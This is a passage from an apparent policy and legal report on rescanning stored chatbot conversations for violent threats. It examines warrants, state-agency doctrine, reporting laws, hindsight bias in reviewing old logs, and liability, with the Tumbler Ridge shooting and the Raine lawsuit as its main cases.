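An order to search for an idea, such as planning an attack on a former employer, would be much harder to justify. The Fourth Amendment requires a warrant to describe specifically what officials may search for. If the warrant relied on a detector, the cut-off score would determine how many people the police investigated, and the judge would need to understand the detector's error rates. Courts haven't set a percentage for probable cause, the level of suspicion a warrant requires, but one correct flag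 in 250, as in the invented archive, is surely too low. The slower check would raise the share of correct flags to about 26%, which the police could at least argue is enough.

The government could reply that the archive as a whole almost certainly contains evidence of some crime, but so does any large city, and a judge can't authorize the police to search every home in it. Geofence and keyword warrants also usually start with a known crime, while a search for future attackers may not.

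### The warrant for two ChatGPT prompts

In at least one US warrant for chatbot logs, the government started with the text of prompts and sought the account they came from. Forbes reported on the warrant in October 2025, and Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, analyzed it the same month. An undercover agent from Homeland Security Investigations had been chatting with the anonymous administrator of several child abuse websites. The administrator told the agent that he used ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts and the answers. The government then asked OpenAI to identify the account that had produced them.

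According to *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025), the ChatGPT warrant was the first known federal warrant for OpenAI user data. It also covered the user's other conversations, name, address and payment details. OpenAI complied and sent a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public.

Pfefferkorn considered the warrant properly limited. It concerned one person whom the agent had good reason to suspect, and the long, specific answers made it very unlikely that anyone else's account would match. In this report's terms, the search was closer to a targeted search than a rescan, because the police already had a suspect and lacked only his name. In *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, Abdalla (2026) also calls the warrant appropriately scoped but warns that governments could misuse the technique.

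The case suggests that OpenAI can search its stored chats for particular text. A later article, *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026), points out that a company able to find one account this way could presumably return a list of accounts. OpenAI's policy requires government requests to "unambiguously identify" the accounts they concern, which should exclude requests for such lists. But OpenAI could change this policy, and a court may not accept it as a reason to refuse an order.

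Google's experience with geofence warrants shows how quickly demand can grow. It received about 9,000 geofence requests in 2019, and by 2021 they made up more than a quarter of all the US warrants it received. Google eventually moved location histories to users' own devices, where it couldn't search them. OpenAI's numbers are still small, with 75 requests for the content of users' chats or files in the second half of 2025, according to its *Government Requests for User Data*.

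### The minister's request in Canada

Section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects people against "unreasonable search or seizure". It binds the state and anyone acting as its agent. No court appears to have ruled on whether Evan Solomon's request that OpenAI reopen flagged cases made the company a state agent.

The Supreme Court of Canada asks whether the search would have taken place, in the same form and manner, without the state's involvement. It developed this test in a case about a police informer, *R v Broyles* (1991), and applied it to searches in *R v M (MR)* (1998), where a vice-principal searched a student for drugs in front of a police officer. The Court found that the vice-principal had acted for the school. In *R v Buhay* (2003), it added that encouraging people to help detect crime doesn't normally make them state agents unless officials intervene in the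 particular case.

The timing of OpenAI's promises supports the argument that it became an agent of the government. Its February 26 letter didn't offer to reopen closed cases, but less than a week later, after Solomon asked, Altman reportedly agreed to. Solomon's statement specified the standards OpenAI would apply and the police force that would receive the reports. Because Solomon's government could regulate OpenAI, the company had reason to treat his request as more than a suggestion.

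However, OpenAI had flagged the conversations itself, wrote the new criteria and would decide which cases met them. Solomon named no suspect and doesn't direct police investigations. He also said Altman had told him reassessments were already under way. If they began before the request, OpenAI would presumably have done them anyway, at least in some form.

The case against treating OpenAI as the government's agent seems somewhat stronger, mainly because Solomon didn't ask about any particular person. A court that saw records of the call and of when the reviews began might decide otherwise. If he had asked OpenAI to rescan every stored chat, the case for agency would be stronger, because the company would have searched conversations it had no plans to reopen. It is also unclear how far the Charter would apply if staff in the United States did the search, since it doesn't normally govern searches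 abroad.

If OpenAI was acting as the government's agent, its review was a warrantless search, and a judge could exclude the resulting evidence from a trial. A dangerous person might then avoid conviction because of the minister's request.

Canadian police may need a warrant even if the company acted alone. In *Buhay*, security guards at a bus station found marijuana in a locker, put it back and called the police, who opened the locker without a warrant. The Court upheld the exclusion of the evidence, although the guards had already seen the drugs. In *R v Spencer* (2014), the police asked an internet provider for the name behind an internet address, and the provider gave it voluntarily. The Court held that the police request was a search. So a company's willingness to cooperate doesn't determine what the police may ask for.

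### Laws on monitoring and reporting

Legislators can require companies to report threats they know about, to look for threats, or both. A duty to report can apply to old conversations even if it doesn't require a search.

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service that becomes aware of a suspected crime threatening somebody's life or safety to promptly inform the authorities, whether the crime "has taken place, is taking place or is likely to take place". It is not settled whether this rule covers chatbots. If it does, a company that found a year-old murder plan in a rescan might have to report it. But Article 8 prohibits governments from imposing a general obligation to monitor users.

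Canada has a similar arrangement for child abuse material. Under a 2011 law, an internet service must notify the police if it has reasonable grounds to believe that somebody is using or has used it to commit certain child abuse offenses, but it doesn't have to search for them. The national reporting threshold that British Columbia's premier requested would extend this kind of reporting duty to threats of violence.

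New York and California require some monitoring of companion chatbots, which are designed for ongoing, humanlike relationships. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and requires companies to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. California's took effect in January 2026 and, from July 2027, will also require companies to tell the state each year how many such referrals they made in the previous calendar year, without identifying users. The first report will cover 2026, so it won't include referrals from before the law took effect. Both laws concern help during a conversation, and neither requires a company to search old chats or call the police.

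A proposed US law, the See Something, Say Something Online Act, would have gone further. Senators introduced it in 2020 and again in 2021, but Congress didn't pass it. It would have required online services to report to the Justice Department suspicious messages connected with serious crimes, including messages they reasonably should have known about. A company with a better detector might have felt obliged to run it on its archive, because a prosecutor could argue that the company should have known what the detector would find.

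Courts in the United States and Canada generally presume that a new law doesn't penalize people for what they did before it took effect. If a duty to report threats began in 2027, a company would therefore be unlikely to be fined for not reporting one in 2025. But if the duty depends on when the company learns of a threat, a rescan in 2028 could trigger it for a conversation from 2025.

It is less clear how the law would apply to old flags. If employees read a conversation in 2025 and decided not to report it, the company already knew about it when the law took effect. A court would have to decide whether the company had to report it then or had to report only what it learned afterward. Legislators could avoid the dispute by specifying which they meant. If they also ordered companies to search old conversations, US defendants would have a strong argument that those searches were the government's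 own and required a warrant.

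## Hindsight bias: judging what could have been detected earlier

After an attack, the attacker's old conversations tend to look like obvious warnings, partly because readers know what happened next. Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how foreseeable it was. It can distort the results of a rescan, because anyone who runs a new detector over old logs may already know which users went on to do harm.

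### Three claims about a missed warning

When people say that a company could have known about an attack, they may mean any of three things:

- The danger was detectable with the tools and rules the company had at the time.
- The company's current tools or rules would detect it.
- The company should have acted.

Suppose the man from March carries out an attack in October. The September detector flags his old conversations, so the company's current tools would have caught him, but the detector it was using in March missed them. Whether the company should have acted depends on other questions, such as whether it had good reason in March to have software read conversations together, and how many harmless people that software would have flagged.

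OpenAI wrote in a letter that it would refer the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account today, under its current rules. In the same letter, it defended the original decision as "based on what we could see at that time". Both statements can be true, because the criteria changed in between. The headline of BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* adds "in hindsight", which readers could easily take as an admission that the original decision was wrong, but the letter contains no such admission.

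Even if OpenAI's reviewers applied the 2025 criteria correctly, the company may still have been wrong not to call the police, because the criteria may have been too strict. Courts face a similar problem when a psychiatric patient dies by suicide. According to *"Magical Thinking," Suicide, and Malpractice Litigation*, they ask whether the clinician's evaluation was thorough enough at the time and, if so, whether the precautions suited the risk the clinician had found. The same test for OpenAI would ask whether reviewers looked closely enough at the account, and whether a ban was an adequate response to what they saw.

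When British Columbia's government sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, it asserted that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). Whether a call could have prevented it depends on what the police would have done in response, which is uncertain even if OpenAI should have called.

### How knowing the outcome changes judgment

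The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments on hindsight in 1975, in a paper reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). He gave students passages of about 150 words on events they were unlikely to know, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the probability of four possible endings. Four other groups read the same passage with an extra sentence that presented one of the endings as true. English-speaking students who weren't told an ending gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, compared with 57% among those told that the British had won.

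Fischhoff made 24 comparisons between students who believed an outcome had happened and students who didn't know what had happened. The first group rated the outcome as more likely in all 24, and 22 of the differences were statistically significant. Their ratings were 10.8 percentage points higher on average, and the difference tended to be larger for unlikely outcomes.

The supposed ending also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the passage said that British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats. In one group of students, those who thought the British had won rated its relevance at 5.8 on average on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. A reviewer who knows that a user attacked a school may likewise attach importance to a question about schools that another reader would pass over.

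In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students who knew an outcome to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still overestimated what they would have known. In a third experiment, students overestimated what other people had known. Reviewers therefore can't correct the bias just by trying to be honest.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how hindsight bias affects judgments of blame. Some participants decided in advance whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Others read parallel evidence as jurors in a trial after a flood and decided whether the city had been negligent not to take the precaution. In the first group, 24% favored the precaution, while 57% of the jurors found the city negligent.

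A decision about a worrying chatbot user resembles the one LaBine and LaBine (1996) studied in *Determinations of Negligence and the Hindsight Bias*. They asked 297 community residents to read about therapists treating potentially dangerous patients. In one version the patient became violent, in another he did not, and a third gave no outcome. People who read that the patient had become violent rated the therapist's actions as less reasonable, although the therapist had known and done the same things in every version.

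Professional training does not reliably prevent hindsight bias. In a later experiment, 235 American psychiatrists read about a young man who had entered a hospital with thoughts of killing and left after 12 days of treatment. Half of them also learned that he had stabbed a man to death five days after leaving. That half rated the risk at his release higher than the others did, but were not significantly more likely to find that his psychiatrist had given substandard care. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* describes an experiment in which hindsight did bias professional judges' assessments of negligence.

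*Psychiatric Malpractice Case Analysis* describes the case of Wendell Williamson, who stopped taking antipsychotic medication soon after his last session with a psychiatrist and whose delusions returned eight months later. He shot and killed two people in North Carolina in 1995, then sued the psychiatrist. A jury awarded him $500,000, but an appeals court overturned the award because the psychiatrist could not have foreseen the shooting. The appeals judges also knew about the shooting, so knowing the outcome does not always lead people to judge that it was foreseeable.

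The effect is moderate on average. Guilbault and colleagues' 2004 meta-analysis of 95 studies found that knowing the outcome shifted judgments by 0.39 standard deviations. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found a larger shift of 0.60. At that size, about 73% of people who know the outcome give a higher estimate than the average person who doesn't.

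FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, lists two failed replications, from 2024 and 2025, alongside the successful one by Chen and colleagues. The meta-analysis and the large replication are stronger evidence for the bias than the two failures are against it. But a moderate average effect doesn't justify dismissing every warning that people notice afterward.

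### Tumors that become visible later

Radiologists have measured hindsight more directly. When a scan reveals a tumor, they can check whether it was already visible on the patient's earlier scans. In a lung cancer screening program at the Mayo Clinic, Muhm and colleagues (1983) found that 90% of the tumors in the outer parts of the lungs were visible on earlier X-rays. But the researchers knew that each patient had cancer and where to look, so the figure doesn't show how many of these tumors the original readers could have been expected to find.

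Two studies compared how radiologists read old mammograms with and without knowing that the patient was later diagnosed with breast cancer. Harvey, Fajardo and Innis (1993) studied the earlier mammograms of 73 women who were later diagnosed. Radiologists who knew the diagnosis found evidence of cancer in 75% of cases, while those who didn't know found it in 41%. Warren Burhenne and colleagues (2000) examined 427 earlier mammograms. The cancer was visible in hindsight on 67% of them, but radiologists who didn't know the outcome considered only 27% suspicious enough to call the woman back for more tests.

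Hiding the outcome therefore removed almost half of the apparent misses in one study and about three-fifths in the other. In the larger study, independent radiologists still found 115 women's scans suspicious without any hint. The researchers also ran detection software on these scans, much as a company might rescan old chats, and it correctly marked 89 of the 115. This is good evidence that better tools can find real misses in old records, but it doesn't show how many healthy women's scans the software would have marked.

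Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison for chatbot logs, and hindsight may distort judgments about logs more than judgments about scans. A tumor has a definite position on a scan and a biopsy can confirm what it is, but reviewers can't confirm from a violent fantasy written in June that its author had already decided to attack someone the following February.

### Searching only the logs of people who did harm

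After an attack, a company usually searches the attacker's logs. If it does this for several attackers, it can count how many showed warning signs, but those logs don't show how many harmless people showed the same signs.

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, 10 of whom later attack someone. The company chooses a warning sign, such as repeated talk of killing former classmates, and searches everyone's logs for it.

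| | Later attacked someone | Did not | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gave the warning sign | 8 | 20,000 | 20,008 |
| Did not give it | 2 | 9,979,990 | 9,979,992 |
| Total | 10 | 9,999,990 | 10,000,000 |

Only about one in 2,500 users who gave the sign attacked anyone. If the company had searched only the attackers' logs, it would have seen only the first column of numbers and missed this. It could truthfully have announced that 80% of attackers gave the sign, and the public might have concluded that the company had ignored an obvious pattern.

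The sign was 400 times as common among attackers as among other users, so it could help to decide whose conversations deserve a closer look, but it would be a very poor reason to call the police without further evidence.

Research on school shootings has the same limitation. In 2002, the US Secret Service and the Department of Education reported on 37 school attacks by 41 attackers. In 81% of the attacks, at least one other person knew that the attacker was thinking about or planning it. Because the study covered only attacks, the researchers could not tell how often students hear similar talk from somebody who never attacks. Only 17% of the attacks followed a direct threat to the target, which suggests that many attackers would not state a clear threat. This finding is useful for judging OpenAI's old criteria because it was available long before 2025.

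A full rescan covers both groups, so it can supply the missing numbers. The results can still mislead if investigators then read one group more closely than the other. If they took days to read an attacker's log line by line but only a few minutes to read each of the 20,000 other logs, they would find more warning signs in the attacker's log partly because they had looked harder there.

### The moderation scores in the Raine case

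Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide for months before he killed himself that April. They argued that the company had detected the danger, citing scores from its moderation software, which estimates how likely a message is to contain self-harm, violence or other sensitive material.

According to Raine and Raine's *First Amended Complaint*, the software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, scoring 181 of them above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. Yet the software scored Adam's last photo, which showed his preparations, at 0%.

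It is unclear who produced these scores and when. The Raines describe them as what OpenAI's "own systems recorded" in real time. But they attribute the photo's score to the company's Moderation API, which outside developers can also use. They also write that an analysis of whole conversations "would have revealed" warning signs, which suggests that nobody had done one. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* quotes the same figures, and plaintiffs normally don't receive a company's internal records until after they sue. The family's lawyers may therefore have run the messages through the tool after Adam's death, though OpenAI may also have had scores from when the messages were sent.

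The origin of the scores determines what they prove.

| How the scores arose | What they would prove |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's software produced them during the conversations | The software detected signs at the time, though perhaps no employee saw them |
| Somebody ran the same version of the software after Adam's death | A tool that existed at the time could detect the signs, whether or not OpenAI was using it on his chats |
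| Somebody ran a later version after his death | A later tool could detect the signs |

Even scores from the time would not show what the company should have done, because the Raines give no figures for other users. Adam's father told a US Senate committee that Sam Altman had estimated that 1,500 people a week might talk to ChatGPT about suicide and then kill themselves (Raine, 2025). He added that OpenAI and Altman "know who these people are", but an estimate of how many such people exist doesn't identify them. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If both rough estimates are right, about one in 800 of these users died by suicide in a given week.

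A company doesn't need to be close to certain before it acts on suicide risk, though. It can offer help to all of the million users, since a needless offer does little harm. False positives therefore weaken the Raines' argument that ChatGPT should have stopped certain conversations much less than they would weaken an argument for calling the police. In August 2025, OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, so even a perfect detector would not have led to a referral under its rules.

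The rise in flagged messages may largely reflect Adam's heavier use of the chatbot, which grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. The number of flagged messages increased about tenfold, but their share of his messages may have changed little. Someone who already knew the outcome would probably plot the number, which rises steeply, while a detector that tracked the share might have found nothing unusual.

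The Raines also say that OpenAI's documentation lists an accuracy of up to 99.8% for its software in detecting self-harm. Accuracy is misleading for rare content. If one message in 1,000 concerned self-harm, a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

OpenAI responded that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats, which needed more context, and gave the court the transcripts under seal. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reported that, in its court filing, OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. This supports OpenAI's defense, but it also suggests that ChatGPT repeatedly detected signs of distress during the conversations, which makes it harder to argue that the danger was undetectable at the time.

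### A fair test of an old decision

To test an old decision without letting the outcome influence the result, a company could first finalize the detector and its cut-off score before anyone opens the logs of people known to have done harm. Otherwise, engineers could adjust the cut-off until the detector flagged the attacker, then announce that it would have caught the attack.

The company would next mix the attacker's log with logs from similar users who are not known to have harmed anyone. For the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account, the comparison logs could come from other accounts that OpenAI banned for violent content in mid-2025 without calling the police. These users should also be similar to the attacker in age, country and how much they used ChatGPT, so that reviewers can't pick out the attacker by an irrelevant difference.

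Each log should end on the date of the original decision, so the test of the first account would leave out everything the shooter wrote on her second. Reviewers should see what the original staff could see and have about the same time to read it, because an expert who spends a week on one log may notice something that someone with five minutes and a long queue could not.

Reviewers must not know which users did harm, or how many of the logs came from attackers. This is difficult with a notorious case because reviewers may recognize it from the news. The company could remove names and places, hire reviewers from countries where the case got little coverage, and ask them afterward whether they recognized anyone.

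A language model's training data can also introduce hindsight bias. If a company trained its new detector on text from after February 2026, that text may have included articles about the shooter and her conversations. The detector might then flag her log because it resembles those articles. The company should use a model whose training data ends before the attack, or at least check whether changing the identifying details in the log changes the result.

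To separate the claims about past and present rules, the company needs two groups of reviewers. Suppose 20 reviewers apply OpenAI's 2025 criteria to the shooter's log and 99 others, and another 20 apply the current criteria to the same logs. The results might look like this:

| Criteria | Reviewers who would refer the shooter | Average number of the 99 others they would refer |
| --- | --- | --- |
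| June 2025 | 5 of 20 | 4 |
| Current | 16 of 20 | 30 |

These invented results would support OpenAI's statement that it would refer the account today. They would also suggest that its original decision was a normal application of the old criteria, since 15 of 20 reviewers made the same choice. The drawback of the new criteria would be that reviewers would report 30 of the 99 other users instead of 4. Whether OpenAI should have used looser criteria in 2025 would still be a matter of judgment, but people could base their arguments on measured results.

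One attacker is too few to measure recall. The company would need to repeat the test on every case it knows of, including people the police stopped in time and attackers who never made national news. It would also need a random sample of ordinary accounts to estimate the false positive rate.

So far, OpenAI has published no test of this kind, and its statement about the account came from people who knew about the attack.

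### What reduces hindsight bias

Telling people to ignore the outcome works badly. Students in Fischhoff's study failed to ignore it, and Kamin and Rachlinski found no significant improvement when they warned some of their mock jurors about hindsight and asked them to consider how else events might have turned out.

Writing down reasons for several possible explanations can reduce hindsight bias. Arkes and colleagues (1988) asked 194 neuropsychologists to judge the probability of three diagnoses for a patient. Some knew which diagnosis was supposedly correct and had to estimate what they would have thought without knowing. Those who first wrote down a reason for each possible diagnosis showed less hindsight bias. A reviewer of an old chat could likewise write down why the user might have been planning an attack, writing fiction or expressing anger, and cite something in the log for each.

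Listing many alternative outcomes can increase hindsight bias rather than reduce it. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) had people read about the war in Nepal that Fischhoff had used in his research and think of ways it could have ended differently. People who had to think of ten showed more bias than those who had to think of two, probably because they found the task difficult and concluded that the real ending must have been likely.

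Experience may reduce hindsight bias somewhat. In the experiment with psychiatrists, members of a professional association for forensic psychiatry showed no significant hindsight bias in their risk ratings. However, they rated the risk higher than their colleagues did even when they didn't know the outcome, so they may simply have been more cautious.

Hiding the outcome is the most dependable method, because reviewers can't be influenced by something they don't know. It also produced the large differences in the mammogram studies. A company can prepare for a later investigation by having reviewers record their reasoning when they make a decision, including how likely they think violence is and what further evidence would lead them to call the police. The investigator would then have an estimate from before the attack instead of having to reconstruct one.

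### Warnings from the time

Hindsight bias can't explain a warning that someone gave before the attack. If OpenAI's own reviewers thought in June 2025 that the user was dangerous, the company can't defend its decision by saying that the danger became clear only afterward.

There is some evidence that they did. About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to call the police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation. In September 2026, people who were at the school during the shooting filed 30 lawsuits alleging that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the police, OPB reported. The plaintiffs also allege that the global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators.

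Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the decision, and denied that political or public relations concerns played any part. In the remarks OPB quoted, he did not address whether investigators had recommended a referral. The plaintiffs made part of their claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning they believe it but can't yet prove it from direct knowledge.

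A recommendation at the time to refer the user would be strong evidence that the danger was detectable with the tools OpenAI had, but weaker evidence that management was wrong to reject the referral. Investigators may also have urged referrals for other users who never hurt anyone, and nobody remembers those warnings because no attack followed. If investigators recommended 20 referrals a year and management rejected one, the rejection would need a very good explanation. If they recommended thousands, management would have had to turn some down, and whether it was wrong to reject this one would depend on how the warning compared with the rest.

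Either way, a court could read what the investigators wrote in June 2025 and what they recommended in other cases from that period, so it would not have to rely on anyone's memory of how dangerous the user had seemed.

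## Acting on an old hit: reports, stale evidence and liability

Suppose a rescan in October flags a chat from March in which a user describes how he would shoot his former manager at a warehouse. He names the manager, the entrance and the gun he would use, but gives no date. A reviewer agrees that it looks like a plan. The company now has to decide what to do about a chat that is seven months old.

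### The company's choices

| Choice | What it can achieve | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | Spares a user who was angry or writing fiction | Leaves the manager in danger if the plan is real |
| Read more of the user's chats | May show whether he returned to the idea or dropped it | Exposes more of his private writing |
| Contact him | Lets him explain, or accept help | Warns him if he is dangerous |
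| Ban him | Stops him from planning further on that account | Ends the company's view of what he is planning |
| Refer him to the police | Lets officers check things the company can't, such as whether he owns a gun | May bring armed police to a harmless person's door |

Reading his later messages is usually the sensible first step. After seven months, a few extra hours rarely matter, and what he has written since March may settle whether to refer him. If he wrote in September that he had bought the gun, the company should call the police that day. If he wrote in June about a new job he enjoys and never mentioned the manager again, the case for a referral is weak. If he stopped using the chatbot in April, reviewers will learn nothing more.

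A ban on its own is a poor response to a credible plan, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account shows.

### When a company may tell the police without an order

In the United States, the main law on voluntary disclosure is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, found in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2018). It generally prohibits the providers it covers from disclosing the contents of customers' communications to anyone. An emergency exception applies if the provider believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury "requires disclosure without delay". Until 2002, the danger had to be "immediate", but Congress removed that word from the rule on contents.

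Another exception lets a provider give the police material that it "inadvertently obtained" and that appears to concern a crime. A rescan deliberately searches for such material, so its hits are unlikely to qualify.

The emergency exception covers disclosures to a "governmental entity", which the Act defines as a federal, state or local body in the United States. If the warehouse were in Alberta, the company could give Canadian police the user's name, because the Act restricts disclosing customer records only when the recipient is an American authority. But the emergency exception wouldn't let it send them the chat. It could send the chat to the FBI, which could pass it on. OpenAI's report about the Brazilian farmer took that route, and so did Anthropic's report about a man in South Korea who had threatened its headquarters, according to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI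 and South Korean police* (2026). The exception doesn't cover disclosures to private individuals either, so a company might break the law if it warned the manager by telling him what the chat said.

All this matters only if the Act covers chatbots, which is disputed. Pfefferkorn argues that it does. Courts have treated what people send to websites as electronic communications for over 20 years, even though a computer receives it. The agent who sought the warrant for two ChatGPT prompts also relied on the Act, though Pfefferkorn concedes that he may have copied the wording from his usual template.

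On December 3, 2026, US district judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She was deciding whether to unseal the shooter's logs, so another court could still decide differently in a case about a referral.

One reason to doubt that the Act applies is its rule for storage services, which protects contents only if the provider has no authority to access them for other purposes. Chatbot companies reserve the right to check chats for misuse, and many train on them. In 2024, a California appeals court used similar reasoning to hold that the Act didn't protect messages held by Snap and Meta. In *Snap Inc. v. Superior Court of San Diego County* (2025), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the state's Supreme Court to reject that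 view. If the appeals court was right, a company that rescans its archive strengthens the argument that its users' chats fall outside the Act. If they do, the company could call the police without an emergency, but the chats could also lose protection from civil subpoenas. *From Prompt to Production*, an article in a Colorado bar journal, notes that the Act may prevent providers from handing over chats in response to such subpoenas.

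Canada's PIPEDA permits a company to report in two situations but does not require a report in either. The company may give information to a government institution on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a past, ongoing or imminent crime. It may also disclose information to anyone, possibly including the manager, who needs it because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security, but it must then tell the user in writing without delay. The crime provision has no such notice requirement, so a company that wants to avoid alerting the user has a reason to prefer it.

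In the European Union, a company needs a legal basis under the GDPR to report a user, and it probably has one for reporting a credible threat in an individual case. If the Digital Services Act covers chatbots, reporting a suspected threat to life may be compulsory. But according to its introduction, the Act provides no legal basis for profiling users to identify possible crimes. A company might therefore have to report what a rescan found but be unable to use that duty to justify the rescan.

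### Whether an old chat can show an emergency

The US exception depends on what the company believes on the day it discloses the chat, so an old chat can still justify emergency disclosure. If the user wrote in March that he would attack during the November stocktaking, the danger would be greater in October than when he wrote it. Recent messages returning to the plan would also be evidence of a current emergency. Without an upcoming date or recent messages, the company knows only that the man may have been dangerous in March, even if its staff have just discovered the chat.

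The Supreme Court of Canada considered a similar problem in *Smith v Jones* (1999). A man awaiting sentencing had told a psychiatrist, in a confidential interview arranged by his lawyer, about a plan to kidnap and kill sex workers in Vancouver. The Court allowed the psychiatrist to disclose the danger. It considered whether there was a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, whether the harm would be serious, and whether the danger was imminent. It said that a danger can be urgent even if the harm is some time away, but that a remark made in a passing fit of anger will usually not be enough.

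By that standard, the March chat is clear and serious because it names the victim and describes a killing, but it may not show an imminent risk. OpenAI's own test for a referral also requires imminence, so its reviewers would need more than the old chat unless they were willing to assume that a user who wrote a detailed plan still intended to carry it out seven months later.

### Stale evidence in warrant law

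If the company makes a referral, the police may want a warrant to search the man's home or phone. Before issuing one, a judge must find probable cause to believe the evidence is there now. In *Sgro v. United States* (1932), the Supreme Court rejected a warrant that an official had reissued after three weeks without fresh evidence. Lawyers call evidence "stale" when it is too old to support a search.

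Courts decide whether evidence is too old to justify a search by considering what the police are looking for and whether it is likely to still be there, rather than by applying a fixed time limit. A small quantity of drugs may be gone within days, while a computer file can survive for years. In *United States v. Seiver* (2012), the Seventh Circuit upheld a search for child abuse images that took place seven months after the suspect had handled them online. The judges reasoned that people who obtain such images often keep them, and that investigators can often recover deleted files.

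Even evidence of images can become stale if nothing suggests that the person kept them. In *United States v. Raymonda* (2015), the police knew only that somebody using the suspect's internet connection had briefly opened a page of abuse images nine months earlier, possibly by accident. The Second Circuit ruled that this was too little to justify a search, but it admitted the evidence because the officers had acted in good faith.

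An old plan is different because the police want to know what the man intends now, and a search can't recover an intention as it can a deleted file. They might still find the gun, or notes on his phone. But they would first need reason to believe he had committed a crime, and describing an attack to a chatbot often isn't one. If he had already taken steps toward the attack or threatened the manager, the March chat could be valuable evidence of that crime, however old it was.

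Some laws let judges temporarily take away a person's guns even if no crime has occurred, but the age of a threat still matters. California tells judges to consider recent threats against other people, and defines "recent" as within six months of the request. Florida's law covers threats from the past 12 months. A judge who accepted the March chat as a threat could count it as recent in Florida but not in California, though both states also allow other evidence of danger.

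### How long a stated intention stays predictive

Studies of attackers show that many plan for weeks or months. In a 2018 FBI study of 63 active shooters in the United States, 77% of those whose planning time was known had planned for at least a week. The Secret Service's 2002 study of school attacks found that just over half of the attackers had the idea at least a month beforehand. A month-old chat can therefore be very important, and the Tumbler Ridge case shows that an eight-month-old one can be too. But these studies cover only attackers, so they don't show how often people drop such plans.

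Warren and colleagues (2008) followed 613 people in the Australian state of Victoria for ten years after a conviction for threatening to kill. In that time, courts convicted 44% of them of further violence and 3% of them of homicide or attempted homicide. An old threat can therefore be evidence that someone is still more dangerous than average years later. However, these threats were serious enough to lead to convictions, and most of the later violence may have been unrelated to them.

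Persistence seems to matter more than a single statement. Grisso and colleagues (2000) asked more than 1,100 psychiatric patients in the hospital about violent thoughts and followed them for 20 weeks after discharge. Reporting violent thoughts in the hospital predicted later violence in some groups, including patients who still reported them after discharge. A company with an old hit therefore has good reason to check whether the user kept returning to the subject.

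Nobody appears to have measured how quickly a violent statement to a chatbot loses its value as a warning, so any cut-off age for referrals is for now partly a guess. A company with a large archive could measure part of this by counting how many users who describe an attack mention it again after one, three and six months.

### Tarasoff and the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

American law doesn't usually require people to protect a stranger from somebody else's violence. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969, a student named Prosenjit Poddar told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

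In 1976, California's Supreme Court held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect a person when they determine, or by the standards of their profession should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger to that person. California later limited therapists' liability to cases where a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Therapists can now avoid liability by making reasonable efforts to notify the victim and the police.

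Mark Stacey, whose wife died in the attack at the Tumbler Ridge school, relied on this precedent in a court filing on October 29, 2026. He argued that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including the shooter (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

On November 18, OpenAI and Sam Altman asked the court to dismiss all 41 lawsuits. They argued that they had no duty to warn the police, and that the rule for therapists doesn't apply because neither they nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. They also argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots the same way it protects books and video games.

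The licensing argument is a strong objection to applying the *Tarasoff* rule literally, but it may not defeat the claim. The 1976 decision rested on the special relationship between therapist and patient, and California's Supreme Court has since recognized other relationships that create a duty to protect. In 2018, it held that universities owe students reasonable protection from foreseeable violence in the classroom. The plaintiffs would need to show that OpenAI's relationship with a user is close enough to create such a duty. OpenAI can reply that its software handles almost all contact with users, while a therapist meets each patient in person.

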